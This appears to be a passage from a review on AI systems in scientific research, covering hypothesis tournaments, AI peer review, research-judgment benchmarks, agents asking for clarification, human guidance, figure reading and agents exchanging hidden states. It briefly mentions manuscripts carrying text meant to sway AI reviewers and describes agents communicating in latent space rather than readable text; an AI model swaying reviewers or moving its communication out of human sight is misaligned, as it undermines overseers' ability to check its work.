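For a hypothesis rated 1400 against one rated 1200, this is $1/(1+10^{-0.5})$, or about 0.76. The first should win about three comparisons in four. After a comparison, the new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ controls how far ratings move. With $K = 32$, a common value in chess, the favourite gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat. The formula for the expected score is the one Robin uses, with $10^{R/400}$ as a candidate's strength, so the two systems rank ideas in much the same way.

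In Co-Scientist's tournament, a language model decides which hypothesis wins, whereas in chess the rules determine the winner. The rating therefore measures how well a hypothesis does in arguments judged by that model. The rating is also relative, so one hypothesis will finish first even if all of them are false.

Gottweis and colleagues tested whether higher-rated answers were more likely to be correct by running the system on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Higher-rated answers did tend to be right more often, and picking the top-rated answer to each question gave 78.4% accuracy. This is reasonable evidence for questions that people have already answered. With a new hypothesis, the same family of models both makes the arguments and judges them, so an error they share may go undetected.

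The leukaemia drug that worked in the laboratory shows that this process can produce a good idea. But we can't tell how much the ranking contributed unless somebody also tests ideas it placed near the bottom.

### AI reviewers at conferences

Peer review is how scientists usually evaluate one another's arguments in words. AI conferences receive so many papers that they have begun to use AI for part of the process, and some have studied the effects.

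Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?*, built an AI system to give feedback to peer reviewers at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. The system looked for vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks, and sent optional suggestions on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% updated their reviews, and together they adopted over 12,000 suggestions. The updated reviews were 80 words longer on average, and researchers who did not know which version was which found them more informative. Reviewers in the feedback group also had longer discussions with authors.

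Because the system chose reviews at random, the feedback probably caused the difference in discussions. The 80-word figure is harder to interpret because it comes only from reviewers who chose to make changes. A clearer review can still be wrong, and the trial did not establish whether reviewers became better at telling good papers from bad ones.

AAAI-26, another large AI conference, had an AI system write reviews itself. Biswas and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system reviewed all 22,977 papers in under a day. Each review was labeled as AI-written and appeared alongside human reviews, without a score or recommendation. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to human ones on technical accuracy and suggestions for the research, among other qualities, though authors may judge a review more kindly when it doesn't score their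 paper. The multi-stage system was also much better at detecting scientific weaknesses than a model with a simple prompt, so a poor review from a chatbot doesn't show the best AI can do.

The Agents4Science conference, held in October 2025, went furthest, with AI systems as reviewers and main authors and people as co-reviewers and co-authors. *Exploring the Use of AI Authors and Reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the conference, which received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48. It was a demonstration and had no comparison group. Research from 2024 found that language models tend to favour their own text, so a conference where similar models write and review could select for their shared style.

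A manuscript can also contain text meant to sway an AI reviewer.

AI reviewers can be far too lenient even when nobody is trying to influence them. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones, with labels derived from ICLR reviews. Experts judged some of the proposals again without seeing the finished papers. On these, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, caught 5.4% of the weak proposals and passed all the sound ones. When prompted to be more aggressive, it caught 55.6% of the weak proposals but passed only 74.4% of the sound ones.

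By Bayes' theorem, the first kind of approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound by

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{weak})} = \frac{1.000}{0.946} \approx 1.06$$

So approval raises the odds that a proposal is sound by only 6%. With the aggressive prompt, approval multiplies those odds by 0.744/0.444, or about 1.7. That is more useful but still weak evidence, and the model also rejects a quarter of the sound proposals.

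### Choosing between proposals

Choosing between two proposals avoids the problem of leniency, because a reviewer can't approve both. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used this format for research on AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, first alone. They then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

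The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, a researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other and was strongly confident after the discussion. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of pairs, and the rest were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from chance.

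Baig and colleagues looked into why and found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions in the scoring guide not to focus on this. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, usually preferring the proposal that the expert liked less. When the researchers hid the question, models improved by 17 points on these 18 pairs. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that part of the failure comes from overvaluing answers that fit the question rather than from an inability to judge research. Partly for this reason, Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with experts.

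The human figure also needs careful interpretation. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading a proposal. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that the models had no chance to discuss anything. One of the developers replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

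Agreement with experts may not be the right target, because experts disagree so much. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) describes 60 comparisons between AI proposals and ones derived from published papers, each judged by three graduate students with reviewing experience. The AI proposals won 25, lost 25 and tied 10. The judges were unanimous in only 5% to 12% of cases, depending on the question, while three people choosing at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would be unanimous about 11% of the time. In the study by Si and colleagues, experts preferred AI ideas to human ones before the ideas were carried out, but not afterward.

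*TastyBench* avoids relying on expert opinion by asking models to predict how quickly papers will gather citations. Models from late 2025 did badly, but its developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of how good a project is.

Agents that do research also have to judge their own work. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of computing and the central questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did the engineering without human help, but the original researchers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, partly because the agents had misjudged what would make a result publishable.

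### Telling a good review from a fluent one

The quality of the writing is a poor guide to the quality of the research. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI proposals with human papers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. AI reviews probably have the same weakness, since the same models write them.

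Here are two comments that a reviewer might make on Robin's comparison of ripasudil with the earlier drug Y-27632 (both are made up):

> The results are promising, but the evaluation would benefit from additional controls and a fuller discussion of limitations.

> You used 100 micromolar of ripasudil and 20 of Y-27632, so the larger effect may come from the larger dose. I would test both drugs at several matched doses. If the difference disappears, you can't say that ripasudil is better.

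The first comment would fit almost any biology paper. A quick way to spot such a comment is to attach the review to a different paper in the same field and ask whether anyone would notice. The second comment disputes a specific step in the argument. The researchers can check the doses in their own records, and they know which result would answer the objection.

A model can invent a specific flaw, so a specific criticism isn't necessarily correct. An editor can test an AI reviewer by changing the paper. The assessment should change if the editor removes a necessary control or reverses a key result, but not if the editor only rewrites the prose. A fluent reviewer that hasn't followed the argument may do the opposite. The editor also needs to include papers without planted flaws, because a reviewer that complains about everything will find every planted flaw too.

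## Taking and giving guidance

The criticism of Robin's doses is also guidance on what the researchers should do next. Gómez-Pérez wanted scientists and AI systems to guide each other. To take guidance, a system has to work out what a scientist wants when the instruction leaves a lot unsaid, and to give guidance, it has to judge what the scientist already knows and can do.

### What an instruction leaves out

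Suppose a scientist tells an AI agent to "test both drugs at matched doses". The scientist doesn't specify the doses, the number of repeats or how long to treat the cells. The scientist also doesn't mention that the last vial of one drug is reserved for another project, because everyone in the laboratory knows that. The agent can ask, state an assumption and carry on, or carry on and report afterwards what it did.

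Asking is worthwhile when

$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the agent's own guess is wrong, $L$ is the cost of a wrong guess and $c$ is the cost of interrupting the scientist. If a guess has a 20% chance of wasting a 12-hour run, the expected loss is 2.4 hours, so a ten-minute question is a bargain. For the colour of a graph, stating an assumption is enough. But the agent can only estimate $p$ if it notices that something is missing.

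When an agent analyses data, having it report what it did afterwards is the weakest option. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that some researchers describe exactly what they want to estimate, while others just write "find me something interesting". An agent given the vague instruction chooses its analysis after looking at the data. Even if it carries out that analysis correctly and describes it accurately, its p-value will generally not be valid, because the data influenced the choice.

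Suppose there is no real effect and the agent tries $k$ independent analyses. The chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^k$, which is about 40% for ten analyses. An agent's choices can be replayed, unlike a person's, so a researcher could shuffle the data to remove any real effect, give the agent the same prompt many times, and count how often it still reports one.

### Whether agents ask

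Researchers often discover what they left out of a question only when they see the answer. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and DR Tulu, one of OpenScholar's successors. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version of a researcher's question contained information missing from the first. Of these first versions, 45% lacked some of the scope (such as the period or population), 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer (such as what to compare).

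Wen's team then removed such details from questions in three existing test sets and gave both versions to three research agents. Removing even one detail made the answers fit the original question noticeably worse, but the citations still supported the answers about as well. A scientist who checks only the citations could miss that the agent has answered a different question. The agents tended to fill gaps with assumptions from their training, and often went ahead without asking even when they noticed a gap. Three people is a small sample, and the percentages come only from questions that someone rephrased, so they don't show how often questions are too vague.

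In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on ordinary computer work, such as setting file permissions and transcribing audio. They blurred or removed the goal, the background information or the restrictions in 48 tasks. They then tested five models in four kinds of agent software, for 20,160 runs in all. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks that agents finished fell by 57 percentage points. When the restrictions were unclear, it fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73 points.

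The last figure is a little unfair to the agents, since nobody can reliably obey a rule they haven't been told. The broken restrictions are still a problem for a laboratory, because a finished task looks like a success. Huang and colleagues also estimated that answering the agents' questions would mostly have helped them finish more tasks, and that most of the broken restrictions would have remained. An agent can notice that it has no goal, but it can't easily see that a restriction is missing, so scientists should state restrictions at the start instead of waiting for the agent to ask.

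Agents may also fail to ask for help when they are stuck. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), letting agents request help improved performance little because they rarely asked. Letting people step in whenever they chose raised one weaker model's success rate on a set of tasks from 6.7% to 66.7%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that even when agents do ask, the answers recover only part of the performance lost to vague instructions, and that models differ widely in how they ask.

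Training can make agents better at judging when to ask for clarification. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question about 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it decided correctly whether to ask 84% of the time. The second figure is more useful, because an agent that asked about every instruction would score 100% on the first.

### When the user pushes back

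Scientists also guide a system by objecting to its answers. The system should change its answer in response to a good objection and keep it in response to a bad one, so a test has to measure both.

Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 answers right, and a user replies "I don't think so" to every answer. If the model abandons 30% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones (made-up rates), it gives up 24 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Most of the answers it abandons were right, even though it is twice as likely to yield when it is wrong. A more accurate model with the same rates would abandon even more right answers, so objecting without a reason is a poor way to check a good model. Giving a reason is better because the model can examine it.

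Eulig's Claude agents resisted a false claim that they could check against data. But in the earlier experiments on explanations, a planted hint of the user's view was sometimes enough to change a model's answer, although nobody in those experiments objected to an answer the model had already given. Scientists who want an independent opinion should therefore ask for it before they reveal their own.

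### Research with and without a scientist's comments

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) offers an early comparison between an AI system working alone and the same system working with human guidance. The system takes a research idea from a person, reviews the literature, runs experiments and writes a report. In the guided mode, it stops after each stage so that a researcher can accept the work or send it back with notes.

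Outside reviewers rated the papers the system wrote alone 3.8 out of 10 on average, and those written with a researcher's notes 4.38. Papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference averaged about 5.9. The notes raised the ratings for technical quality and soundness but hardly changed those for significance and contribution.

The researchers who wrote the notes rated the experiments only 2.38 out of 5, whereas other readers had given 3.2 to experiments that the system ran alone with the same model. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute the lower rating to the difficulty of getting agents to do exactly what the researchers had in mind. People with a definite plan also notice departures from it that an outside reader would miss.

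The study also gives a reason to distrust AI judges in such comparisons. An automated reviewer scored the papers written without human help 6.1 on average, 2.3 points higher than people did.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, tried seven levels of human input on the same ten topics. A paper counted as acceptable if it scored at least 5 out of 10:

| Human input | Valid papers | Average score | Acceptable papers |
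|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| At three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| At six important decisions | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| At the end of every phase | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| At every step | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |
| Only before the experiments | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Only after the experiments | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |

(The paper gives the last column as percentages of the valid papers.)

Human input at a few important decisions did best, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it beats both full autonomy and approval of every step. The advantage over no input, seven acceptable papers against five across ten topics, is suggestive but could easily be luck. The paper gives two counts of how often people intervened in the best version, 6 and 19, though both are lower than the counts for approving every step.

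A good comment can change a paper's findings. On one topic, the system compared ways to choose a model from a small sample. Without human input, it wrote a complete paper in which all eight methods had exactly zero bias. The software that checks reported numbers accepted the zeros because the experiment had really produced them. In the other run, a person asked the system to check whether the methods gave different results at all, and the final paper reported real differences.

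Human comments may matter less when a run goes well without them. In *PaperClaw* (2026), a paper the system wrote alone and one it wrote with human feedback both scored 7.0, while a run that stalled before producing results scored 3.0. *PaperClaw* concludes that guidance mainly helps the weakest runs. This is plausible, but each 7.0 is the score of a single paper, and the two papers were on different topics.

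In *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), the system summarises its findings in ordinary language and proposes hypotheses between rounds of research, and a scientist selects, edits or replaces one before the next round. Working alone, the system built the most accurate classifier of variable stars among those tested, though its lead over Kosmos was not statistically significant. At predicting the effects of protein mutations, a version with an expert choosing the hypotheses beat an autonomous run of the same system and all but one of 106 published methods.

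A scientist can't choose the next hypothesis well without understanding what the agents have done so far. *DiscoveryAgent* therefore includes a separate agent that answers questions about the work. In one test, the researchers planted errors, and people who could question this agent reported them at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and code.

### How Alpöge guided Claude

Levent Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis is an example of guidance by analogy. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account at length. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis for function fields, which resemble the whole numbers but are easier to work with. One such proof, by Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, counting some zeros more than once. Anything like multiplicity is hard to find among the whole numbers.

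Alpöge had noticed two very different ideas in a simplified "toy setting" and wanted to combine them. Alpöge directed the search towards a realistic setting that resembled the toy one, where they examined chains of an operation called a theta lift, with each link meant to imitate multiplicity. Claude then suggested using $\sqrt{X}$ links for a sum of length $X$, or a thousand links for a sum of a million terms. Alpöge thought this one line would astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The account runs from 6 October 2026, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

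The instruction "find the setting that resembles this one" is very incomplete by the standards of *AM-Bench*. It could work because Claude knew the mathematics well enough to fill in the missing details and Lean could reject a wrong step. A biologist who gives an agent an equally incomplete instruction may have to wait months for an experiment to show that the agent guessed wrong.

Alpöge was able to guide the work without understanding all of it. Alpöge admits having little mastery of the area that the later stages relied on, and possibly making some poor choices in the argument. It is unclear how much the guidance contributed, because nobody ran the same search without Alpöge, and the account is one participant's recollection, with a timeline that Claude compiled.

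### Advice for beginners in the laboratory

The best evidence on guidance for manual work comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks without a teacher. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of summer 2025.

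Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference was not significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its designers had expected about 40% of people with AI and 19% of the others to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

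Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may be better than text for teaching skills such as keeping cells free of contamination or seeing whether they are healthy. This sounds right, but at least part of the problem was bad advice rather than the use of text. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, a very hands-on task, in which 69% of the AI group and 55% of the other group succeeded (a difference just short of significance). It did not help people finish the DNA task, which depends on choosing the right fragments and chemicals, and for which the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

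Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to what current models can do for beginners. But its finding that using the models more did not predict success at growing cells may still hold for newer models. Beginners may not recognise a wrong answer, whereas an expert can discard the bad parts of the same advice. Beginners may also not know what to ask next, and 40% of those with AI never sent it a photograph.

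### Describing experiments to a coding agent

AI systems can give very good guidance when the work is done on a computer. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a model designed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research but could not run any code. It described each experiment in words to a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which ran it and wrote back a report. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each problem, worked through the same coding agent with no other AI help. The agent was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

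Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{computing time the model needs to reach it}}$$

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing time as the experts. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

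Having to describe every experiment in words didn't seem to hurt Opus 4.8's performance. Its multiplier was 0.84 when it designed experiments for a separate coding agent and 0.80 when it did everything itself, a difference well within chance. But the coding agent was also Opus 4.8, so descriptions it found clear might still leave out details that a person or another model would need.

Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. *TasteVal* gave models clear goals and a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems, two models' multipliers roughly halved, though with so few problems this could be chance. *TasteVal* doesn't test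 whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

### Readers with different knowledge and languages

The novices in Hong's trial and the experts in *TasteVal* need different guidance. An expert may want only the dose and the reason for it, while a beginner also needs to know what can go wrong and how to recognise it. A system can ask about the reader's experience, but it can also infer some of it from their questions. In one test question, Wen and colleagues replaced "non-aspirin NSAIDs", a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, with "pain relievers". That phrase also covers aspirin, paracetamol and opioids, so the system should ask which drugs the person means, or state its assumption and teach them the narrower term.

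A scientist whose first language isn't English may know a concept but not the English word for it. They can ask the question in their own language, which is an advantage of natural language over a formal notation that everyone has to learn. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) cite research showing that scientists from non-English-speaking countries use AI writing help disproportionately often, and welcome this because it lowers a barrier unrelated to the quality of the science.

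But a model polishing a sentence may also strengthen its claim, for example by changing "suggests" to "shows", and an author who reads English less easily may not notice. Having a different model translate the polished text back into the author's language would make some of these changes easier to spot.

### Keeping people in charge

Heidari and Mohseni propose a general rule for how far scientists should rely on AI. They assume that AI becomes better than people at the core tasks of science, so their argument doesn't depend on the mistakes AI makes now. Like Gershman and Botvinick, they see human understanding as an aim of science, and they add that it should serve human ends.

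They derive two conditions for handing a task to AI. First, the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable people must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. AI may propose questions, but a named researcher must endorse each choice for stated reasons and be free to reject the proposal.

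For writing, this means that authors may let AI elaborate on an argument they have worked out, provided that they can defend every claim it adds. A reviewer or an audience at a talk can check this by asking the author to justify a claim, whereas nobody can see whether the author thought of it before asking a model. An author could rehearse answers that a model wrote, but follow-up questions make that harder.

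The paper itself is an example. Heidari discloses that Claude suggested the wording of the two conditions, which the paper uses with minor changes. By the paper's standard, this is acceptable if Heidari and Mohseni can defend the conditions, and they defend them against five objections.

One objection to insisting on human-led research is that people could die waiting for a cure that AI alone would have found sooner. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment that works in trials before anyone understands it, as they did with general anaesthesia. They say the scientific record should label such a finding as verified but not yet understood. In exceptional emergencies, a democratic process could let researchers postpone understanding altogether. They concede that time and money spent explaining known results can't be spent finding new ones.

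### Could human direction become the slow step?

The opposing view is that AI will soon work so fast that waiting for people wastes most of its value. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that an autonomous system successfully carried out research on 86 of 107 problems. If people have to approve the direction of each project, their decisions could take up most of the time. Let $h$ be the share of a project's time that human decisions take now, and suppose AI does everything else $s$ times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

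$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

If human decisions take 10% of a project's time and AI does the rest 100 times faster, the project goes about 9 times faster. Human decisions then take 92% of the shortened project's time, and no further improvement in AI could make the project more than 10 times faster than originally.

This is a strong argument against having people approve every step, and the *AutoResearchClaw* results suggest that such approval may not improve the papers much anyway. It is a weaker argument against having people direct the larger choices. *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026) argues that human steering should be integral to research systems, partly because ideas that AI selects by itself often disappoint when carried out. Heidari and Mohseni would also let AI make many routine choices under standards that people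 set. A scientist could then decide once which disease to study and which risks are acceptable, and leave hundreds of smaller decisions to the agents.

Understanding is harder to speed up in this way. Alpöge's guidance evidently didn't stop Claude from reaching a proof within six weeks, but mathematicians still have to work out why the proof succeeds. If AI produces results faster than people can absorb them, scientists can either use the results and keep a growing list of what they don't understand, or slow down. Heidari and Mohseni prefer keeping the list, and would first try to understand the findings whose failure would do the most damage.

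## Exchanging what words carry badly

Some of the results that people will have to absorb were never in sentences. Gómez-Pérez wanted language to be the main medium, but accepted that papers also present knowledge in diagrams, tables and equations. Anyone can describe a table in prose, but readers will have trouble using the description.

### What a description leaves out

This small table comes from *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It covers the last days of a study of how long animals with three genotypes lived. (The data contain no death for "censored" animals, for instance because they left the study early.)

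| Genotype | Animals | Deaths on day 26 | Deaths on day 27 | Censored | Estimated survival to day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S/S, +/+ | 89 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2.2% |
| S/P, +/+ | 71 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1.5% |
| S/S, +/DEL | 45 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

"Hardly any animals lived to day 28, whatever their genotype" is a fair summary and enough for many readers, but it omits the group sizes needed to judge whether the small differences in survival are meaningful. The table shows that all 45 S/S, +/DEL animals died by day 28. If they had the same 2.2% chance of survival as S/S, +/+ animals, the probability that all 45 would die is $0.978^{45}$, or about 37%, so the lack of survivors is weak evidence of a real difference.

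One long sentence could hold all 15 numbers, but a reader would have to turn the sentence back into a table to use them. The table summarizes 205 individual records and doesn't show when the censored animals dropped out of the count.

The published graph also does not match the records. In the graph, the S/S, +/+ group dies out first, but in the records only the S/S, +/DEL group dies out. Zhang and colleagues could not reconcile the two. A description based on the graph would have repeated the graph's version without showing that the records differ.

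Equations can lose their grouping when read aloud. A standard formula for the growth of a population with limited resources, $rN(1-N/K)$, becomes "r times N times one minus N over K". A listener could mistake this for $rN - N/K$ or $rN(1-N)/K$. With $r=1$, $N=50$ and $K=100$, the correct formula gives 25, while the two misreadings give 49.5 and −24.5.

The arrangement of atoms in a molecule is hard to describe in words. Ethanol and dimethyl ether both have two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and an oxygen, but at room temperature ethanol is a liquid and dimethyl ether is a gas. SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as strings of characters, distinguishes them as `CCO` and `COC`. English can distinguish them too, but an English description of a drug with several rings would be long and easy to get wrong.

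A description of raw data covers only the questions its writer thought of. *Scaling Science* gives the example of a study that looks only at the final yield of a reaction. Somebody who later wants to know how fast the reaction went, or whether the catalyst wore out, needs measurements taken throughout the reaction. The paper also cites researchers who searched about 22,000 old mass-spectrometry records for unrecognised reactions and confirmed some with new experiments.

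### How well models read figures

Many models can now look at a figure directly instead of depending on someone else's description. Zhang and colleagues asked 16 models to read 1,119 plotted values from biology preprints with released data. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came within 5% of the true value 87.5% of the time, but within 2% only 73.8% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but the test favours figures that are easy to read.

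Many of the models' errors were on values between the labelled marks on an axis. One bar ended at 4.99, visibly past the last label, 4, but eight of the 16 models answered 4. Logarithmic axes are hard to read because equal distances stand for equal ratios. A model that answered 300 when the true value was 252.59 had misjudged the position by 7.5% of the distance from 100 to 1,000, but its answer was 19% too high.

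Other tests cover more recent models. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) uses scientific images such as gels, and a task counts as solved only if the model gets it right in all three attempts. Chartography, from Surge AI, covers specialised charts such as survival curves and contour maps. Mercor has extended CharXiv, an older test based on charts from research papers.

| Test | Best model | Score |
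|---|---|---|
| PlotGround, within 5% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.5% |
| PlotGround, within 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% |
| Mercor's extended CharXiv | Muse Spark 1.1 | 86.4% |
| Chartography | Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% |
| VIALS-AA | Gemini 4 Carbon | 64% |

GPT-5.5 scored 94.6% on the original CharXiv but 82.7% on Mercor's version. The new questions may be harder, or some of the old ones may have been in the training data. Either way, a high score on an old test is a poor guide to how well a model will read a new figure.

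Inspecting an image more closely doesn't always help a model read it correctly. In one VIALS-AA task, the model has to find protein spot 22 on a gel and estimate the protein's weight from the scale at the side. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and correctly answered 40–50 kilodaltons. Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times, drew grids and guide lines, and answered 50–70. It apparently measured from the printed label "22" instead of the faint spot below it.

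The easiest remedy is to send the data along with the figure. Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent 500 questions about plotted values and the text of each paper. The agent got 90.0% right at 41 cents a question when it had the figures, and 97.4% right at 11 cents when it had the source tables instead. When it had both, it opened the table for 492 questions and the figure for only 20.

A shared representation also has to let each side edit what the other made, which is still difficult with diagrams. In *Diagram-MMU*, Bo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 3,700 scientific diagrams. The models answered questions about the diagrams well but struggled to edit them or turn them into drawing code. If a scientist asks such a model to move one arrow, it may change other parts of the diagram too.

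Models have improved quickly at molecular structures. On an earlier test that Georgia Tech describes, GPT-5 was 86.2% accurate at recognising structures but only 43% accurate at generating them. In November 2026 OpenAI released MedChemBench, a set of 99 questions drawn from research papers and patents. In one, the model must assemble a molecule from three parts while keeping a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and made a ring with only 15. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026) that Astra earned 95.4% of the points for molecular structure, but only about half of those for choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties.

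### Models that never learned from words

Scientists often leave numerical predictions to specialist models. AlphaFold, for example, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts where each atom will be. It learned from known sequences and structures, and what it learned is in its parameters. Nobody wrote that knowledge down in sentences, and AlphaFold can't explain it in words, just as AlphaZero couldn't explain its chess concepts.

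A language model can still make this knowledge available to someone who asks in English. Suppose a biologist wants to know whether two amino acids in a protein are close enough to touch:

1. The language model looks up the protein's sequence and writes a short piece of code that sends it to the predictor.
2. The predictor returns a file of coordinates and a confidence score for each amino acid.
3. The language model runs more code to measure the distance. For atoms at $(1,2,2)$ and $(4,6,2)$, in ångströms, it is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2+0^2} = 5$.
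4. It reports the distance in a sentence, along with the predictor's confidence in that part of the protein.

A protein of 300 amino acids has over 2,000 atoms even without the hydrogens, so the file contains more than 6,000 coordinates, while the sentence gives one number. This is fine as long as the biologist also gets the file and can ask about another pair.

The language model can report the output accurately and still mislead the biologist, because the predictor may be wrong. *Scaling Science* points out that structure predictors perform poorly on flexible regions, such as the loops that antibodies use to bind their targets. Programs that design proteins can also end up optimizing a design for the predictor's score rather than for how the protein actually behaves. When researchers used AlphaFold3 to screen designs from one such program, BindCraft, a substantial proportion of AlphaFold3's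 positive predictions were false. The language model's report should name the predictor and keep the word "predicted", because "the protein is predicted to bind" is easily shortened to "the protein binds".

### Passing hidden states instead of text

When the recipient is another language model, the sender may not need to produce text at all. A language model computes with hidden states, its internal lists of numbers, and turns them into words only at the end. The receiving model then turns the words back into numbers. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, built Interlat to skip this detour. It works like this:

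1. The sender reads a task and generates a plan as usual. Just before it picks each token (a word or piece of a word), its last layer produces a hidden state.
2. Interlat collects these hidden states, $h_1, \dots, h_L$, one for each token of the plan, and sends them instead of the text.
3. A small neural network called an adapter rescales them for the receiver.
4. The receiver gets the task in the normal way, followed by the hidden states between two markers:

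$$[e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i), h_1, \dots, h_L, e(x_j)]$$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of numbers the receiver would normally look up for token $x$, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the markers. Every model first turns incoming tokens into such lists, so hidden states can replace the lists.

The receiver has to learn to use these messages. Du and colleagues trained it to take the right actions, to respond differently to hidden states from another task, and to act much as it would with the written plan. They also mixed ordinary token lists into the messages during training. Without this mixing, one model's success rate on familiar tasks fell from 70% to 33%, and without the adapter it fell to 4%.

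The main test used household tasks in a simulated home. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar tasks that the receiver completed. In the last column, the receiver got random numbers in place of the message, with the same average and spread as real hidden states.

| Receiver | Hidden states | Text | No message | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 65.4 | 62.4 | 62.2 | 64.9 |
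| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 57.5 | 47.3 | 44.0 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70.9 | 60.8 | 58.4 | 64.9 |

Hidden states worked better than text with all three receivers. But with the larger Qwen model, random numbers worked almost as well, so the content of the message can't explain much of the gain. Random numbers also worked better than text with Llama. The small Qwen model gives the best evidence that the hidden states carried something useful, because it performed much worse with random numbers.

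On mathematics problems, a model that received another model's hidden states through Interlat got 36.9% right, compared with 34.4% for one that received text. A single model trained on full written plans did better than both overall, at 38.4%, although Interlat was slightly ahead on the hardest problems.

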